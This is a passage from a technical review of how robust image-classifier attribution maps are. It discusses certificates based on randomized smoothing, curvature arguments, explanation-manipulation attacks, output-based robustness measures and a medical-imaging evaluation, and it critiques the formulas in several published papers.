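The certificate also covers only the case where the whole top-k set stays unchanged. A relaxed version guarantees that the original top k features stay within the new top k₂. With k = 15 and k₂ = 20, at most five other features can enter the top 15, so the top-15 intersection is at least 67 per cent. Raising k₂ slightly above k increased the certified budget considerably, but further increases added less and less.

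CORGI takes about a minute per image even on this network, which has only four small convolutional layers. Gu and colleagues write that it performs well only on small networks. CORGI does not certify the label, so a user who also wants that guarantee needs a separate certificate and must take the smaller of the two budgets. In Gu and colleagues' tests, CORGI's budget was almost always the smaller one.

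### Averaging over noise

Levine and colleagues get certificates for large networks by computing the map differently. They start from SmoothGrad, an existing method that adds random noise to many copies of an image and averages their gradient maps. If an attacker changes the image slightly, the distribution of noisy copies stays almost the same, so the average map cannot change much.

To make this exact, they scale each map so that its scores run from 0 to 1. Let h̄ᵢ be the average score of pixel i under normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. Pixel i is certain to stay at or above pixel j if

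$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(\bar h_i) - \frac{2\rho}{\sigma}\right) \ge \bar h_j$$

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The 2 is there because pixel i may fall while pixel j rises. If the noise is four times the perturbation limit (σ = 4ρ), a pixel with an average of 0.90 is certain to stay at or above every pixel with an average of 0.78 or less.

A guarantee about the order of pairs of pixels also guarantees how many pixels stay in the top-k set. Suppose k = 100 and the 60th pixel is certain to stay above the 140th. If fewer than 60 of the original top 100 remained, at least 41 newcomers would have replaced the others. The newcomers all originally ranked below 100th, so at least one ranked 141st or lower. But the first 60 pixels are certain to stay above that newcomer, so they must be in the top 100 too, which contradicts the assumption that fewer than 60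 remained. At least 60 of the original pixels therefore stay in the top 100.

In practice, the program estimates the averages from q noisy copies, with a possible error of

$$c = \sqrt{\frac{\ln\!\big(2n/(1-p)\big)}{2q}}$$

for n colour values and confidence p. With 50 copies of an ImageNet image and 95 per cent confidence, c is 0.395, so two scores must differ by at least 0.79 on a scale from 0 to 1. Levine and colleagues therefore used 8,192 copies, which lowers c to 0.031. Each copy needs its own gradient map.

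Even then, ordinary SmoothGrad had almost no certified overlap. The solution was to set the top scores in each noisy map, say the top 10 per cent, to one and the rest to zero before averaging. A pixel's final score is then the share of noisy copies in which it is in the top set. Setting only the top 1 per cent of scores to one and the bottom 90 per cent to zero worked nearly as well, which suggests that a few very large gradients had squeezed the other scores too close together.

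This certificate applies to the averaged map of zeros and ones. The simple gradient map of the same image may be as fragile as before. The guarantee compares the map estimated from the original image with the exact average for the perturbed image. Nobody can compute that exact average, so comparing two estimated maps requires a further allowance for error.

A low certified overlap does not prove that a map is fragile. SmoothGrad with squared gradients had a certified overlap of at most 0.02 per cent on ImageNet, yet it held up about as well as the relaxed version of the new method in an attack on CIFAR-10. Levine and colleagues also plot the relaxed version's certified overlap alongside its overlap under attack on CIFAR-10, and call the certificate loose for larger perturbations.

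In *Certifiably Robust Interpretation via Rényi Differential Privacy*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2021) rank the pixels for each noisy copy, give each rank a fixed number of points, and average the points across copies to produce the final map. They change the shape of the noise to suit the type of budget, so their certificate also covers limits on the change to each colour value, as in the original top-k attack. They report a tighter certificate than Levine and colleagues', and about 10 per cent more robustness in experiments.

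### Certifying single pixels

A doctor who knows that the certified overlap is 60 per cent still doesn't know which 60 per cent to trust. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, assess each pixel separately. In the map for each noisy copy of the image, they set the top K per cent of pixels to one and the rest to zero. They certify a pixel as important if it is in the top K per cent in more than three quarters of noisy copies, and as unimportant if it is outside the top K per cent in more than three quarters. Otherwise they give no verdict. Because they draw only 100 copies, they use a statistical test to allow for sampling error.

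The study tested twelve attribution methods on five ImageNet networks. For maps of the input pixels, the simple gradient and integrated gradients had almost no certified pixels. RISE, which covers random parts of the image and records how the prediction changes, had the most, followed by layer-wise relevance propagation. The noise was heavy, with a standard deviation of 0.15, or 38 steps out of 255 if colour values run from 0 to 1. The uncertified pixels show that rankings are unstable under such noise, which is a weaker finding than showing that a small perturbation can change them.

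The share of certified pixels also has a chance level. If a method ranked pixels at random, each pixel would fall outside the top 5 per cent in 95 per cent of noisy copies, so with enough copies the test would certify nearly every pixel as unimportant. Anani and colleagues found a similar problem in the networks' final layer, where the simple gradient had one of the highest certification rates on ResNet-18 because it produced almost the same uninformative grid each time.

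### How small the certified perturbations are

The smoothing certificates of Levine and colleagues and Anani and colleagues cover perturbations of limited l2 length, whereas the original top-k attack limits the change to each colour value. Changing every value in a 224 by 224 colour image by 8 steps out of 255 gives an l2 length of 12.2, far more than these certificates cover. The last column below spreads each permitted change evenly over the image, assuming colour values from 0 to 1.

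| Certificate | Map it covers | Certified limit | Change per colour value, in steps out of 255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gu and colleagues, one traffic sign | original class activation map | 0.0009 for each value | 0.23 |
| Levine and colleagues, ImageNet | average of maps of zeros and ones | length of 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Anani and colleagues, ImageNet | vote over maps of zeros and ones | length of 0.10 | 0.07 |

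An attacker may instead concentrate the change in a few values. A length of 0.03 allows one colour value to move by 7 steps, or 58 of the 150,528 values to move by one step each. The traffic-sign limit is smaller than a single step, so an ordinary 8-bit image file cannot store a change that small. These certificates therefore do not show how maps behave under the perturbation limits used in published attacks.

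### The bound for uniformly smoothed maps

Wang and Kong tried in 2024 to certify the cosine similarity of two maps. They average maps over points drawn evenly from a ball of radius r around the image. If the balls around the original and perturbed images overlap, the two averages partly use the same points. The averaged map can therefore move by at most

$$a = M\,\frac{V_U}{V_S}$$

where M is the greatest length of any single map, V_S is the volume of one ball, and V_U is the volume that belongs to only one of the two. If c is the length of the original averaged map, they conclude that the cosine is at least c/√(c² + a²).

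The last step is wrong. It assumes that the worst change is at right angles to the map, but a change that points partly backwards turns the map further. Take a map (1, 0) and a change of length 0.6. Their formula guarantees 0.86, but the change (−0.36, 0.48) gives (0.64, 0.48), whose cosine with the original is 0.80. The correct minimum is

$$\sqrt{1 - a^2/c^2}$$

if a is smaller than c. If a is larger, the map can turn to any direction and there is no guarantee. The published formula falls below 0.71 exactly when a exceeds c, and all the lower bounds listed for MNIST and ImageNet are below 0.65.

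The ImageNet case shows why such numbers cannot be guarantees. The smoothing radius is 3.5 and the perturbation has length 0.5. In 150,528 dimensions, a ball overlaps very little with even a slightly shifted copy of itself, so the two balls share almost none of their volume. The two averages are therefore taken over almost entirely different points and need not be similar, yet the listed bound is 0.30.

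The choice of M is also doubtful. Completeness limits only the sum of the attributions, not their individual sizes, so it does not support Wang and Kong's claim that integrated gradients is well bounded. For the same two settings on MNIST, even their own formula cannot give a value above 0.46 if M is valid, because an average of maps cannot be longer than the longest map. They list values from 0.51 to 0.64, so they probably used an M that was too small.

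None of the 200,000 attacked images violated the bounds. But attacks only give upper limits on the worst case, so a bound that is too high can pass this test if the attacks miss the worst perturbations.

The calculation uses 100,000 noisy copies by default. Wang and Kong report that it takes about 15 seconds per ImageNet image. With 100,000 copies, that would require computing nearly 7,000 integrated-gradients maps a second, so they probably used fewer copies for ImageNet. Smoothing did not always help under attack. On CIFAR-10, it lowered the IG-NORM model's top-k intersection from 71 to 67 per cent and its tau from 0.51 to 0.45.

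### Kendall's tau

Anani and colleagues list earlier certificates for top-k overlap, ranking thickness, distances between maps and how fast a map can change, but none for Kendall's tau. None of the certificates described here bounds it either.

Even a valid lower bound on the cosine would guarantee little about the ranking of pixels. The theorem that links cosine and tau concerns averages, and the map of 101 pixels with its faint pixels reversed had a cosine of 0.998 and a tau of −0.96. When a map is scaled to length 1, two pixels whose scores differ by g can swap places only if the cosine falls to √(1 − g²/2) or lower. A guaranteed cosine of 0.9 therefore protects the order of only those pairs that differ by more than 0.62. If no score is negative, each such pair must include a pixel that scores above 0.62, and a map can have at most two of those, so the guarantee covers at most 1,564 of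 the 306,936 pixel pairs in an MNIST image.

Counting protected pairs does give a route to a certificate. If a share s of all pairs is certain to keep its order, and there are no ties, then

$$\tau \ge 2s - 1$$

The pairwise guarantee of Levine and colleagues holds for all pairs at once with the stated confidence, so a program could count the protected pairs, though they do not report that number. More than half the pairs must be protected before the lower bound on rank correlation rises above zero. Averaging zeros and ones helps certify a top-k set, but it could make it difficult to protect that many pairs. If a fifth of the pixels have averages near 1 and the rest have averages near 0, only the 32 per cent of pairs with one pixel from each group are well separated, and the bound is −0.36.

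Li, Li and Chen (2025), in *Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution*, do certify pairs in a ranking, but they rank training images by their influence on a prediction, and the perturbation changes the training data. On CIFAR-10 they certify 68.7 per cent of pairs. If that share of the pairs in one ranking were certified simultaneously, tau would be at least 0.37. They measure the size of a perturbation with a distance based on the network's features. With ordinary Euclidean distance, they could not certify any pairs.

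## Whether a low score faults the model, the explanation method or the measure

Even an exact worst-case score would not show why a map changed. The network may respond differently to the two images, in which case a good map should differ too. The attribution method may describe the network badly. The measure may also exaggerate a small difference between the maps, or assume the two images are equivalent when the network responds to them differently.

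### Curvature in the model

Ghorbani and colleagues trace the fragility of gradient maps to the network itself. For a small perturbation δ, the gradient changes by approximately

$$\nabla S(x+\delta) - \nabla S(x) \approx H\delta$$

where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. It is zero for a linear model, and the simplest model with a nonzero Hessian is a single neuron, S = g(w·x), which adds up the colour values with weights w and passes the sum through a curved function g. Relative to its size, each score in the map then changes by

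$$\frac{g''(w\cdot x)}{g'(w\cdot x)}\,(w\cdot\delta)$$

An attacker makes w·δ as large as possible by moving every colour value by the full budget ε in the direction of its weight's sign. The terms then all have the same sign and add up to ε‖w‖₁, where the l1 norm ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. If all d weights equal 1/√d, so that w has length 1, the total is ε√d. With a budget of 8/255, that is 0.9 for an MNIST digit, 1.7 for a CIFAR-10 image and 12.2 for an ImageNet image with 150,528 colour values. If the changes have random signs instead, most of the terms cancel and the total is typically about 0.03, whatever the size of the image.

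The growth with image size depends on the weights being spread out and the budget staying fixed. If only 100 weights are nonzero, and these are equal, the l1 norm is 10 and the total is 0.31 for an image of any size. Ghorbani and colleagues suggest that preprocessing may give the images a fixed length. A typical colour value would then shrink as 1/√d, as would a budget set as a fixed share of that value, and ε√d would stop growing.

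### One neuron cannot reorder the pixels

The one-neuron argument has a gap, because the relative change is the same for every pixel. The gradient is w multiplied by a single number, g′(w·x), so after normalisation pixel i has the score |wᵢ|/‖w‖₁ at every image where g′ is not zero. Any perturbation would therefore leave the top-k intersection at 100 per cent and Kendall's tau at 1. The model isn't fragile by Ghorbani and colleagues' own normalised definition, although they call it the simplest model that is susceptible to attacks on its interpretation.

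Pixels can change places only if the map combines at least two neurons with different weights. An appendix to the same paper covers this case with a two-layer network:

$$S(x) = \sum_j v_j\, g(w_j\cdot x), \qquad H\delta = \sum_j v_j\, g''(w_j\cdot x)\,(w_j\cdot\delta)\, w_j$$

Here vⱼ is neuron j's weight in the output. A perturbation can raise one neuron's slope while lowering another's, which changes the proportions of the map. The earlier four-pixel model, in which two pairs of pixels swapped places, is a network of this kind, with g(z) = z²/2 and one neuron for each pair.

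Image size also matters here. If two neurons each receive half of an ImageNet image's colour values with equal weights, a budget of 8/255 can raise one neuron's input by 8.6 and lower the other's by the same amount. A large image could therefore make reordering easy, but this example doesn't establish how often that happens in trained networks. For a ReLU network, the argument strictly applies only to the smoothed copy that the attack uses.

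### Curvature with the output held constant

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, make the geometric argument more precise. Their attack chooses a target map hᵗ and looks for an image that minimises

$$\|h(x_{\text{adv}}) - h^t\|^2 + \gamma\,\|g(x_{\text{adv}}) - g(x)\|^2$$

where h is the map and g is now the network's whole output. The second term penalises any change in the output, with a weight of γ. In one example, they gave a picture of a dog the map of a cat. In another, the target map spelled out a sentence announcing that someone had manipulated the explanation. They tested six attribution methods on VGG-16, a convolutional network, with 100 ImageNet images per method. All the labels stayed the same, and the median change in the vector of class probabilities was only about 0.001.

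Images with the same class score form a surface, and the gradient at any image is at right angles to that surface. If a small step along the surface turns the gradient a lot, the surface must bend sharply. For example, if a model takes two pixels and computes the score S = ½(x₁² + x₂²), images with the same score lie on a circle, and the gradient is (x₁, x₂). Moving from (0.51, 0.50) to (0.50, 0.51) keeps the score at 0.255 but reverses the order of the pixels in the gradient map. Each pixel changes by 0.01, which is less than 3 of the 255 steps in pixel intensity.

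For networks that use softplus, Dombrowski and colleagues prove that

$$\|h(p) - h(p_0)\| \le |\lambda_{\max}|\; d_g(p,p_0) \le \beta\, C\; d_g(p,p_0)$$

Here h is the gradient scaled to length 1, p and p₀ are two images on the same surface, and d_g is the length of the shortest path between them along the surface. λ_max is the strongest curvature nearby, and C depends on the network's weights. β sets how sharply softplus bends, and a large β makes it resemble ReLU. The theorem requires that the gradient's length stay above some minimum and that the nearby part of the surface be connected.

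In the two-pixel example, the curvature is 1.40 and the path is 0.014 long, so the scaled gradient can change by at most 0.020. This is a turn of about one degree, which is enough to reverse the ranking. A tight limit on how far the gradient turns therefore doesn't guarantee that pixels with similar scores keep their order. Because the upper bound rises with β, the theorem gives no guarantee for ReLU networks, but this doesn't prove that they are fragile.

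Ghorbani and colleagues had sketched a related bound, based on how fast the gradient of each layer can change. They assumed that the maximum rate of change of a product is the product of the factors' maximum rates, which is false in general. For example, x changes at a rate of 1 everywhere, but x × x changes at a rate of 20 at x = 10. Dombrowski and colleagues avoid the problem by summing each layer's contribution to the second derivatives.

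Based on their theorem, they also propose replacing ReLU with softplus, at a β of about 1, only while computing the map, which leaves the predictions unchanged. This largely restored the original maps for manipulated images. Attacks aimed directly at the smoothed maps were also less successful than attacks on the ordinary ones. SmoothGrad was about as robust but typically needed 10 to 50 noisy copies, whereas the smoothed network needed only one backward pass.

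The same network can have both fragile and more stable maps, so its curvature alone doesn't determine a map's stability. But the smoothed map describes the slopes of a softplus network, not the network that made the prediction. It may be a more useful summary of the original network's behaviour around the image, or it may leave out details that affected the decision, and its stability isn't evidence for either.

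### A correct map can still change

Ghorbani and colleagues distinguish a vulnerable map from a broken method. The simple gradient measures the network's sensitivity at one image before the perturbation and at a different image after it. Both measurements can be correct and still differ, and Ghorbani and colleagues attribute the difference to the network.

In the two-pixel model, both gradients are correct. Integrated gradients with a black baseline assigns the pixels 0.130 and 0.125 before the perturbation, and 0.125 and 0.130 afterwards. These attributions are hard to dispute, because the model's score is ½x₁² + ½x₂² and each pixel's attribution equals its own term. Yet the top-1 intersection is 0 and tau is −1, the lowest possible values.

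People who infer from a low score that an explanation is unfaithful, meaning that it misrepresents what the network relied on, need an argument like this:

1. The two images look alike and have the same label.
2. The network therefore relied on the same pixels in both.
3. A faithful map ranks the pixels by how much the network relied on them.
4. The overlap or tau is low, so the two maps rank the pixels very differently.
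5. At least one of the maps is therefore unfaithful.

The main weakness is the assumption that images with the same label received it for the same reasons. A label only shows which class scored highest, and many different combinations of pixel contributions can put the same class first. The reasons can differ even when the class score is identical, as in the two-pixel model, where both images have exactly the same score but a different pixel contributes more in each.

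The simple gradient also doesn't fit the description of a faithful map, because it can give a score of zero to a pixel that contributed a lot. Someone who reads such a map as a list of reasons may be misled even if no perturbation can change the map.

A low score does not always mean that the maps differ much. The normalised gradient in the two-pixel model changes from (0.505, 0.495) to (0.495, 0.505), a difference too small to see in a heatmap. Random noise and shifts of a few pixels can also lower the standard scores without moving the highlighted region.

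Even if all the premises held, the conclusion would not identify which map is faulty. The original map could be at fault, and the perturbed map could be the better account of its own image. To find out, a researcher would need to test each map's faithfulness separately on its own image, for example by changing the pixels the map ranks highest and recording how far the class score falls.

### A stable map that explains nothing

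A high score doesn't show that an explanation is good, either. An attribution method could return the same bullseye for every image, with the highest score in the centre and slightly lower scores further out. If all its scores are different, the top-k intersection is 100 per cent, tau is 1, and the LENS scores are perfect. The method also has a certificate for any budget, since no perturbation can change its output. But its maps explain nothing, because it ignores both the image and the network.

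An explanation map can be the same for every image and still be correct. For a linear model, the simple gradient gives the model's weights as the map for every image. Stability scores cannot distinguish that map from a bullseye that also never changes, because they only compare maps with each other.

Averaging many gradients makes an attribution map more stable by removing detail, some of which may be noise and some of which may reflect how the network made its decision. A test of faithfulness has to compare the map with the network's output. One such measure, which Kiourti and colleagues call fidelity, repeatedly replaces a random set of pixels with baseline values and records how much the output falls. It then calculates the correlation between these falls and the sum of each set's attributions.

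In their experiments, methods with less stable maps, such as integrated gradients, had higher fidelity. SmoothGrad was the second most stable method by their measure but had the lowest fidelity. They ask whether stability trades off against fidelity. Their evidence is suggestive, but replacing hundreds of pixels at once (half of all the pixels in an MNIST digit) produces images unlike any in the network's training data, and the result may partly reflect how the network responds to such images.

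### Changed outputs behind an unchanged label

Kiourti and colleagues' main objection concerns the choice of images to compare. In their view, tests of attributional robustness largely ignore differences in the model's output, so a low score may reflect a fragile network rather than a fragile attribution method. They call an image x̃ similar to x only if

$$|F_y(x) - F_y(\tilde x)| \le \delta \quad\text{and}\quad \|\tilde x - x\|_2 \le \rho$$

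where F_y is the predicted class's score before the softmax, and δ here is a limit on the change in that score. Their measure, output similarity-based robustness (OSR), is the average l2 distance between the original map and the maps of similar images with the same label:

$$\mathrm{OSR}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\tilde x}\big[\|g(x) - g(\tilde x)\|_2\big]$$

In this formula g is the attribution method, and lower values mean steadier maps.

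To find similar images, they train a generative adversarial network for each original image. One part, the generator, produces images, while another part learns to tell them from about 1,500 copies of the original. An extra term in the generator's loss is supposed to control the change in the class score. As printed, it does something else:

$$\mathcal{L}_y = \begin{cases} |F_y(x) - F_y(\tilde x) - \delta| & \text{if } F_y(x) - F_y(\tilde x) < \delta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

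Suppose the original score is 12 and δ is 5. A generated image with the same score gets a penalty of 5, while one with a score of 7 gets none. An image with a score of 2 also gets none, although the definition excludes it because its score has dropped by 10. The term pushes the class score down by at least δ, and the other parts of the loss must keep it from falling too far. Kiourti and colleagues do plot score changes that stay within the limit.

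Their limit is also loose, so a definition meant to rule out hidden changes in the output still allows sizeable ones. They use a large δ, 5 in their examples, to cover as many images as possible. If the other classes' scores stay the same, a drop of 5 in one class's score lowers its confidence from 99.9 per cent to 87 per cent.

Kiourti and colleagues compared eight attribution methods on digits, CIFAR-10 images and chest X-rays. For each dataset, they trained one accurate network and stopped training another after one or two passes through the data. On CIFAR-10, the two networks were 83.9 and 56.9 per cent accurate. OSR ranked the methods in the same order for both networks on every dataset. An older measure, which compares an image's map with those of nearby training images, ranked integrated gradients last for the accurate CIFAR-10 network but fourth for the less accurate one.

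They take the constant order as evidence that OSR measures the method independently of the network, but the order could also come from the size of the attribution scores. OSR's definition does not normalise the maps, so dividing every score in a map by ten would make the method look ten times as robust. If one method always produces larger scores than another, OSR would tend to rank them in the same order on any network, whether or not they differ in robustness.

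*Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations* (2022) addresses this problem by measuring the percentage change in each explanation and comparing it with the change in the network's internal representation or output. Kiourti and colleagues cite this paper but claim to be the first to define attributional robustness by what the model itself treats as similar. That claim is too strong, though they generate images differently. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) lists the 2022 measures among existing approaches and says the output version uses the class scores before the softmax.

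The objection is sound, and it may apply to some published attack scores. Ghorbani and colleagues report that their attacks hardly changed the network's confidence, but near 100 per cent, confidence can stay almost the same while the class score changes. A fall from 99.99 to 99.9 per cent corresponds to a drop of 2.3 in the predicted class's score lead over its rivals. Kiourti and colleagues did not run the top-k attack, so their results don't show how much of its effect comes from changes in the class score.

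However, changes in the model's output cannot fully explain why the maps change. Dombrowski and colleagues kept the output nearly constant and still made the maps closely resemble targets they had chosen. When they extended the attack to other networks, they also kept the scores before the softmax nearly constant.

### Fragile explanations and fragile predictions

If maps were fragile only because predictions are fragile, a low attack score would also be a sign that the label is easy to change. For a single neuron, the attacks on the map and on the label are the same, because the perturbation ε·sign(w) has the largest effect on both the neuron's score and the size of its gradient.

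With two neurons, the changes that alter the label can differ from those that alter the pixel ranking. In the four-pixel model, darkening all four pixels by 0.1 lowers the class score from 1.105 to 0.725. If the rival class has a score of 1, the label changes, but the first pair of pixels still ranks above the second. The earlier attack on this model, which darkens the first pair and brightens the second, is at 93 degrees to the gradient, so to a first approximation it hardly affects the score.

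Ghorbani and colleagues measured this kind of angle for each of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, between the direction that changes the gradient map most and the direction that changes the class score most. They used their own CIFAR-10 network, retrained with softplus in place of ReLU. They present the histogram as evidence that the two directions are orthogonal.

Their appendix gives a theoretical reason. If the neurons' weight vectors are at right angles, the direction that changes the map most follows a single neuron's weights, while the gradient combines the weights of all of them. With 100 equally important neurons, the angle between the two directions would be 84 degrees. The directions coincide only if a single neuron supplies the whole gradient. The appendix states that they differ unless g′ = g″, but that condition would not make them coincide.

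Angles near 90 degrees are weaker evidence than they seem, because a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and two random directions in that many dimensions meet at 90 degrees, give or take about one degree. The histogram supports the claim that an attack on the map need not be an attack on the label. It doesn't show whether images with fragile maps also tend to have fragile labels, because an image could be highly sensitive in both directions even if they are at right angles.

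Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Are Classification Robustness and Explanation Robustness Really Strongly Correlated?*, compared whole models instead. They trained CIFAR-10 networks with TRADES, increasing the weight α of its robustness penalty. They attacked images to make each image's map resemble that of a target image, using 22,350 pairs drawn from 150 images. The last column below is the squared distance to the target map after the attack, divided by the same distance before it.

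| α | Accuracy under attack on the label | Distance before (×10⁻⁷) | Distance after (×10⁻⁷) | Share of distance left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0% | 10.4 | 6.2 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 23.6% | 16.6 | 10.6 | 64% |
| 2 | 31.8% | 17.3 | 11.0 | 63% |
| 10 | 34.9% | 18.6 | 11.6 | 62% |

The share of the starting distance that the attack removes barely changes as the predictions become more robust, which suggests little connection in either direction between the robustness of the predictions and the attack's success. The distance left after the attack nearly doubles, but the starting distance rises almost as much. Chen, Huang and colleagues point out that the attack removes a larger absolute distance from the more robust models and conclude that it is more successful there. But the absolute difference also grows if the maps contain larger numbers, so the share is a better guide.

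They also designed a training method, SEP, that lowered explanation robustness without changing classification robustness. It did so by flattening the explanation loss, the distance to the target map, around each image. This does not necessarily contradict the curvature argument, because they measured flatness by adding random noise, which can miss the few steep directions that an attack could find.

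In the earlier comparisons by Wang and Kong and others, adversarial training often made the maps more stable, which shows that the robustness of predictions and the robustness of maps can improve together. But neither guarantees the other. *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) reports that low levels of noise reduced accuracy only mildly but made maps much less similar. Part of that gap is expected, because a label changes only when another class scores higher, while a map can change gradually as soon as noise is added.

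### Attacks and ordinary corruption in medical images

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Explainable AI in Medical Image Recognition*, Repetto, Maljkovic and colleagues varied the network, the attribution method and the type of perturbation, which makes it easier to separate their effects. They tested four convolutional networks and four transformers on skin lesions, retinal scans and chest X-rays. They applied eight attribution methods to the convolutional networks and two to the transformers.

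The attack lowers the average score of the original top-k pixels within a perturbation budget of 2/255, a quarter of the usual 8/255, and includes a term meant to keep the predicted label unchanged. As written, it uses raw scores rather than normalised ones, so it could also succeed by lowering scores across the whole map. The natural corruptions were reduced contrast, JPEG compression and speckle noise.

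They reported the structural similarity index (SSIM), the l2 distance and convolution density agreement, but not tau or top-k intersection. Convolution density agreement averages each map over 3 by 3 windows, scales it to add up to 1, and compares how the two maps distribute their weight. It is 1 for identical maps and 0 for maps with no overlap, but unrelated maps can score well above 0. For example, two maps that each spread their weight evenly over a random half of the pixels would score about 0.5 even without the averaging.

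The table gives average scores for ResNet-50 on skin lesions. Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ are versions of class activation mapping that use gradients to weight the feature maps.

| Attribution method | Agreement, attack | SSIM, attack | Agreement, lower contrast | SSIM, lower contrast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple gradient | 0.75 | 0.29 | 0.82 | 0.36 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.65 | 0.28 | 0.74 | 0.52 |
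| DeepLIFT | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.62 |

The measure affects how the methods rank. Under attack, the simple gradient is the second most stable of these six methods by agreement but the second least stable by SSIM. Grad-CAM++ looks very stable when contrast falls, but not when an attacker searches for a harmful perturbation.

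SmoothGrad's scores are almost the same in both conditions, and nearly unchanged under JPEG compression (0.77 and 0.61) and speckle noise (0.75 and 0.61). Repetto and colleagues consider SmoothGrad the most robust method for convolutional networks overall. But it usually draws new random noise each time it computes a map, so two runs on the same unaltered image can also produce different maps. If this randomness accounts for most of the difference, the perturbations barely affected the maps, and the scores mainly measure the randomness. Comparing two SmoothGrad maps of each original image would show whether it does.

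The transformer results show that both the explanation method and the network affect the scores. On retinal scans with a standard vision transformer, maps from AttnLRP, a version of layer-wise relevance propagation for transformers, had an agreement of 0.96 and an SSIM of 1.00 after the attack. LibraGrad, which changes how gradients pass backwards through a transformer, scored 0.81 and 0.59 with the same network and type of scan, so the network alone cannot explain its lower scores. LibraGrad's scores also varied with the network. On skin lesions, its agreement was 0.84 with the standard transformer but only 0.29 with MedViT, a transformer designed for medical images.

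The results for natural corruptions need separate interpretation because Repetto and colleagues did not require the predicted labels to stay the same. Lowering the contrast barely changed ResNet-50's accuracy on skin lesions, which fell from 91 to 90 per cent. JPEG compression lowered it to 77 per cent and speckle noise to 73, so at least 14 per cent of predictions changed under compression and at least 18 per cent under noise. For those images, an unchanged map could be less faithful than one that changed, because the network had reached a different decision.
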